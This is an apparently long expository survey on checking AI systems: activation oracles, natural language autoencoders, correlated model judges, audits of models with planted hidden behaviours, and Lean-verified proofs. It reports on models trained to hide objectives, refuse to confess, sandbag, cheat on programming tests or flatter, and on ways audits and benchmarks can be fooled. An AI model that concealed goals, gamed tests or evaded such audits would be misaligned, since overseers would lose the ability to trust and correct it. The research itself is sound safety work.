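| What the subject learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes typical of each person's name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
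| Invented names and invented attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attributes fitted the names, a describer could guess someone's country from their name. Shuffling the attributes removed this clue, and LIT's accuracy fell almost to zero. The describers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the subject had learned. The test with invented attributes is harder, because the describer has to produce a word it has never seen.

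The team also taught the invented facts to the describer but not to the subject. An accurate description should then score zero, because the subject had not learned the facts. LIT still got between 12% and 45% of answers right, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since the describer had learned at most ten values for each attribute, but even those guesses would draw on the describer's training and not on the subject. The experiments used models with about 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues still consider the approach promising if researchers use better controls.

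### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers, called oracles, on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. One of their tests rules out both easy explanations. The subject model plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Prompts such as "Hint me" don't contain the word, and the oracle was never trained on activations from the Taboo model, so it has to get the word from the activations. A post about the work, also called *Activation Oracles*, reports that oracles beat every other method on two of three tests with secrets.

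*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested oracles on three tasks where reconstructing nearby text can't help. They performed at or near chance on all three. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject wrote it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes running the oracle without activations as a simple control. On questions about censored facts, the oracle answered even more readily without them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests partial fixes, such as supplying activations from several layers, but identifies a better training task as the likely source of most of the improvement.

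Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle can fail to detect a quirk it shares with the model it examines. Developers normally build an oracle from a clean model and test it on a version of that model with an added quirk. Fornasiere and colleagues instead built oracles from models that already had a quirk, either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. The Italian-food oracle rarely detected the food preference in other models, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built from a clean model. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern.

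They propose that the oracle learns to ignore the quirk because it is present in all the activations the oracle trains on, but no training answer mentions it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports a similar failure with Taboo models. An oracle trained on a model with a secret word could not recover the word, although the activations still contained it.

This is shared structure, because the same quirk affects both the subject and the model meant to report it. Fornasiere and colleagues tested a worst case, with small models that fully expressed their quirks. But if an unwanted behaviour appears gradually during training, an auditor may have no clean earlier version to use for building an oracle.

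### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the questions with a reconstruction task. One copy of the subject model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

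The two copies could in principle achieve this with a private code, so the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The team also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

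A claim about what a model believes is harder to check. Some descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. As a control, the team examined 50 ordinary coding conversations and found signs of this suspicion in two (4%). The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never expressed the suspicion in writing. With only 50 control conversations, the true background rate could be as high as about 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence. Better evidence came from altering Claude's internal representation of being tested, which made the measured suspicion rise and fall as expected.

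Individual claims in the descriptions are often wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in the Opus 4.6 descriptions, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several words.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested how much the autoencoders depend on the first stage of training, which uses descriptions written by Claude. In one experiment, every description ended with a demand to destroy Carthage. Later training removed the sentence within 100 steps because it didn't help with reconstruction. In another, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements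 were implausible.

The false descriptions still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 67%. The experiment used one small model, with Claude judging which statements were plausible, and even the normal version made far fewer plausible claims than the Opus one. But it shows that two models can pass accurate information through a mostly false description, so successful reconstruction doesn't mean that a person should believe the text.

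Starting the describer as a copy of the subject also limits what its descriptions can show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The descriptions sometimes named the study even though the autoencoder's own training text never mentioned it. The copy's weights already contained this knowledge. An auditor who wants to know what the subject has learned can use such a description whether the knowledge came from the subject's activations or the copy's weights, but it is weaker evidence that the subject was using the knowledge at that moment.

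### Judges that share the subject's mistakes

A model that grades answers without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and reject a right one if its own answer would have been different.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially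 those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at whether similarity leads to higher grades. Agreement alone is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models will often agree by being right. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, and their errors are independent, they should agree at a rate of

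a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is about 65%. If they agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The study used a version of this measure that also takes each model's confidence into account.

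Nine judges then graded written answers from 39 models. Their grades correlated with each model's similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

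This is evidence of favourable judging, but it doesn't establish that similarity to the judge is the cause. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, and nobody knows how to do this cleanly.

### How much a second judge adds

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Two judges each accept all the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and an answer passes only if both accept it.

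If the judges' mistakes are independent, both accept a given wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12.

| Judges | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passed answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 40 | 95.2% |
| Two, independent | 8 | 99.0% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 24 | 97.1% |
| Two, identical mistakes | 40 | 95.2% |

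Suppose two language models judge the same 200 wrong answers, and each catches 80% of them. The first judge misses 40. The second catches 32 of those if the two judges' errors are independent, but only 16 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlated judges also look more reliable to anyone who measures only how often they agree, because they give the same verdict on 84% of the wrong answers, compared with 68% for the independent pair.

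Adding judges doesn't solve this. If every pair of n judges has correlation ρ, their average verdict is only as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 2. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of judging panels whose title gives almost the same figure, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

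Two quantum computers that share a noise model can make the same error. Suppose noise reduces a signal to 40% of its true value, but the model puts the reduction at 50%. If the true value is 0.6, both machines measure 0.24, double it and report 0.48. More runs bring the two results closer together but no closer to 0.6. Physicists can at least identify the noise model and replace it, as Qedma's team did on Quantinuum's machines with a correction that needed no such model. It is much harder to identify what two language models have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

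### Judging research proposals

Models are least proven as judges where there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were highly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

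The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 60% is less than two standard deviations above chance. The best of 20 models guessing independently would also score about 60% on average. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both ranked among the leaders on general agent benchmarks. The models tested therefore showed little ability to judge proposals as experts do.

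The human figure is also uncertain. To estimate it, Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher outside the original discussion pair. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the pairs met that condition. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and no web searches. More effort might raise both scores. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so some of its difficulty may come from the format.

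### Making model judges more useful

Model judges are useful because human grading is slow, and on narrow tasks their grades can closely match people's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed to grade 50 descriptions for every conversation they tested for signs of suspicion. Their automatic grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 descriptions. Deciding whether a text mentions a test is much easier than deciding which research project is better, so how well a judge does on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

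Using judges from different developers helps a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar characteristics. That difference is small compared with the averages of 60% and 42%, so a panel from several companies will still share many mistakes. Choosing weaker judges to reduce similarity would make the grading worse, since Goel and colleagues found that the grades given by more capable judges depended more on accuracy.

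A better safeguard is to include questions whose answers the researchers know but hide from the judge. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's error separately for each model it grades, because a judge that grades one model accurately may overrate another. This works only if the questions with known answers resemble the rest.

People can also check a sample of the verdicts. Reviewing only the cases in which judges disagree would miss the mistakes they share. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, 24 of the 824 accepted answers were wrong. A person who checked 100 accepted answers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, provided they could recognise the errors. Even experts often disagree about research proposals, so a human check may not settle which verdict was right.

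## Test models with known contents, and machine-checked proofs

Questions with known answers that are hidden from a model judge can show how often the judge is wrong. Interpretability researchers use the same idea when they build a network whose contents they know and check whether their tools find those contents. This test is the closest AI counterpart to a planted check. The closest counterpart to factoring is a mathematical proof, which a program can check regardless of who wrote the proof.

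### Networks built around a known algorithm

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine information from different positions in a text. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without training. For example, the program might calculate, at each position in a list of letters, the share of letters so far that are x. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the activations, so researchers know where the network stores the running share and can tell when a tool for interpreting networks locates it incorrectly.

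Trained networks are messier than compiled ones because they seem to store many concepts in overlapping directions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. The compiler's creators also list limited realism among its weaknesses and doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

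*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) produced test models somewhat more realistic than compiled ones by training networks to follow a chosen algorithm. The method swaps activations between runs during training and rewards the network when its output changes as it would under the algorithm. It also stops components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The trained networks kept the compiled circuits, and the method also worked for larger circuits, such as one for the task with two names.

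The InterpBench rule about outside components is designed to exclude a second working circuit. Ordinary training has no such rule, and the XOR network described earlier ran two methods at once, either of which alone accounted for its outputs. Tests on InterpBench networks therefore don't show whether a tool can handle a second circuit. A tool that fails these tests is probably bad, but passing them doesn't rule out failure on an ordinary network.

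### Searching for a hidden behaviour

With full-sized language models, researchers plant a behaviour instead of an algorithm. They give a finished model extra training, called fine-tuning, so that it shows the behaviour without revealing it when questioned. Investigators who don't know the behaviour then try to identify it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the program that rates replies during training. Three of four teams of human investigators discovered the objective, using tools that included sparse autoencoders. In another exercise of this kind, chatting with the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

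People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56 versions of a Llama model. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained other versions on 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. They also trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

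The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool. The investigator then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from a fixed opening, with a helper | 51.6% |
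| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals, and they helped little without the helper, which wrote a wide range of prompts. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method of discouraging confession. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger method, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

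Some failures were the investigator's fault. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder found features for the input format of programming contests. The investigator had this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Some successes depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from raw text. Another model had been trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had it write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training examples. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training may have no such concentrated set of examples to recover.

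Anyone who knows the list of behaviours can also spoof the benchmark easily. A program that always named the same ten of the 14 behaviours, without examining the models, would succeed 71% of the time, more often than the best tool. The list is now public, so future investigator models may have been trained on it.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

In IBM's doped Clifford circuits, the rule for placing T gates protected the checks, but it also put most of the gates where they added little difficulty. Planting a behaviour in a test model could likewise leave traces that ordinary training doesn't.

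In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found these traces in 33 models fine-tuned on planted subjects. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations. They then translated this difference into words, many of which were about the planted subject. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, one of the words was "culinary". An AI investigator with this information identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator that could only chat with them, even with ten times as many exchanges.

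The team compared this with broader training. General chat training left little or no trace, and training on a specialised field left a weaker trace than planting a behaviour did. This is some evidence that planted behaviours are unusually easy to find, but the comparison isn't exact. Chat training has no single planted behaviour for an investigator to find, so a faint overall trace doesn't show how hard it would be to find one particular behaviour the model learned from it.

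Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, since every planted example shares a subject and the model learns to keep that subject constantly active. Adding just one ordinary text for every ten planted ones greatly reduced the trace. With equal numbers of each, investigators no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any case tested. But the mixture also made one Llama model less likely to treat the false facts as true. IBM's revised circuit involved a similar trade-off, as it was harder to simulate but had a lower certified fidelity.

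Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery* ("model organism" is the usual name for a model with a planted behaviour). They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Six methods added the quirk to a finished model. For the seventh, the team altered part of the original data for one of the model's last training stages and reran that stage, so the model learned the quirk together with everything else in that stage.

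This more realistic method often made the quirk harder to find, although the models showed it about as often. Quirks that models had learned by imitating another model's replies were generally much harder still to find. But no method consistently made the quirk easiest to find across all quirks, tools and types of model. Even with the more realistic method, researchers had chosen the quirk and prepared data to teach it.

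The way a behaviour is planted can also make it harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words as if they came from the last layer. The lens revealed more of the quirk in models that had kept more of their general ability (correlation 0.76 with scores on a knowledge test). They also repeated the fine-tuning of 80 other models, which had a hidden decision rule, using a less damaging method. The models whose general ability improved most also tended to become easier to read with the lens. Crude planting had apparently damaged the models in ways that made the lens less effective.

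Planted behaviours seem easier to find in many cases than behaviours that arise on their own, but the difference depends on the training method and the tool, and sometimes planted behaviours are harder to find. There is no reliable way to convert a success rate on AuditBench into one for behaviours that arise on their own. The second rate is hard to measure directly because nobody has a complete list of the behaviours an ordinary model has picked up.

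### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people use software such as Lean. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows what the steps are like. Let S(a) be the number after a, so that 2 = S(1) and 1 = S(0). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

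2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Each step applies a rule or a definition, and a program can confirm this by comparing symbols. Proofs of deep theorems are far longer and use more rules, but checking them is just as mechanical. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

An author could still try to cheat by adding axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Tao (2026) mentions this trick in *Palomar*, which announces a registry of Lean-checked results. Anyone who adds a theorem as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line, so reviewers have Lean list every axiom a proof uses.

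An author could also exploit a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in such bugs found in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them, but had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

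### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's other zeros have a real part of ½. If true, it would put precise limits on how the number of primes can vary.

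Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the help of the company's AI model Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no written paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the files, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

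Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy that could not run code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them. Many agent benchmarks don't separate the checker from the submitted work in this way, and BenchJack exploited this to get high scores without doing the tasks.

Checking the proof takes little effort compared with finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Anyone whose computer has about 50 GB of memory can download the export and repeat the check.

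On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six kernels in the test accepted the shorter proof. Both versions also prove the corresponding hypothesis for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions.

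### What a person still has to read

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem might appear in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

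Formal statements of the Riemann hypothesis give people very little to read, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. One clause excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, a version without the clause would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes.

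The proof and the tools that compare statements still all rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so they would not reveal an error in that definition. However, the definition comes from the library and not from whoever wrote the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it. It is also short and many people have read it, so relying on it is much less risky than relying on 17 million lines that nobody has read.

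The risk is larger for other theorems. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another AI-generated result, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

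A Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the paper it accompanies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study that found this mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids. The check then establishes the formal theorem but may not show whether the written argument is right. Alpöge's release had no written argument, so it avoided this problem.

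### What the proof shows about Claude

Claude and Alpöge together proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is far better evidence of a capability than a benchmark score, because no solution could have leaked and the kernel would have rejected a persuasive but wrong argument. However, it shows that the pair succeeded once, not how often they would succeed. The kernel would accept the proof even after a thousand failed attempts, just as one correct pair of factors is enough after many wrong ones.

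The certificate also doesn't show how much of the proof came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. It would be identical if Alpöge had written every line, or if Claude had needed only a single prompt. The evidence on that question is Alpöge's own account. He says that he combined two ideas from a simpler problem and steered the work towards the right analogy, and that Claude then went far beyond what he could have done himself. He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved, and Claude compiled the timeline of ideas he published. His account is credible and gives Claude a very large share of the credit, but readers can't check it the way they can check the proof. Logs of the conversations would make it easier to check.

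If understanding means using information appropriately on hard, unfamiliar problems, the proof is strong evidence that Claude understands a good deal of number theory. The evidence would be even stronger if Claude could explain the main ideas, apply them elsewhere and predict where they fail. But if understanding requires a certain kind of internal mechanism, the proof is only indirect evidence, because the Lean files contain none of the model's activations.

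People don't yet fully understand the proof either. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, without proving any of them outright, and takes other results from the Lean code. The proof itself has no such gaps, so people can be certain that a theorem is true while understanding much less about why it is true.

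Factoring has two advantages as a test. Checking an answer requires no interpretation, because everyone agrees on what multiplication means. A customer can also make as many new test numbers as they like by multiplying secret primes, and then measure a success rate. Famous open problems, by contrast, are scarce, and each can test for discovery only once.

As with factoring, the answer alone doesn't identify the process that produced it, so a proof is evidence of a particular kind of understanding only if nothing could have found it without that understanding. Mathematicians failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which shows that the problem was very hard for people, but not which internal processes could have solved it.
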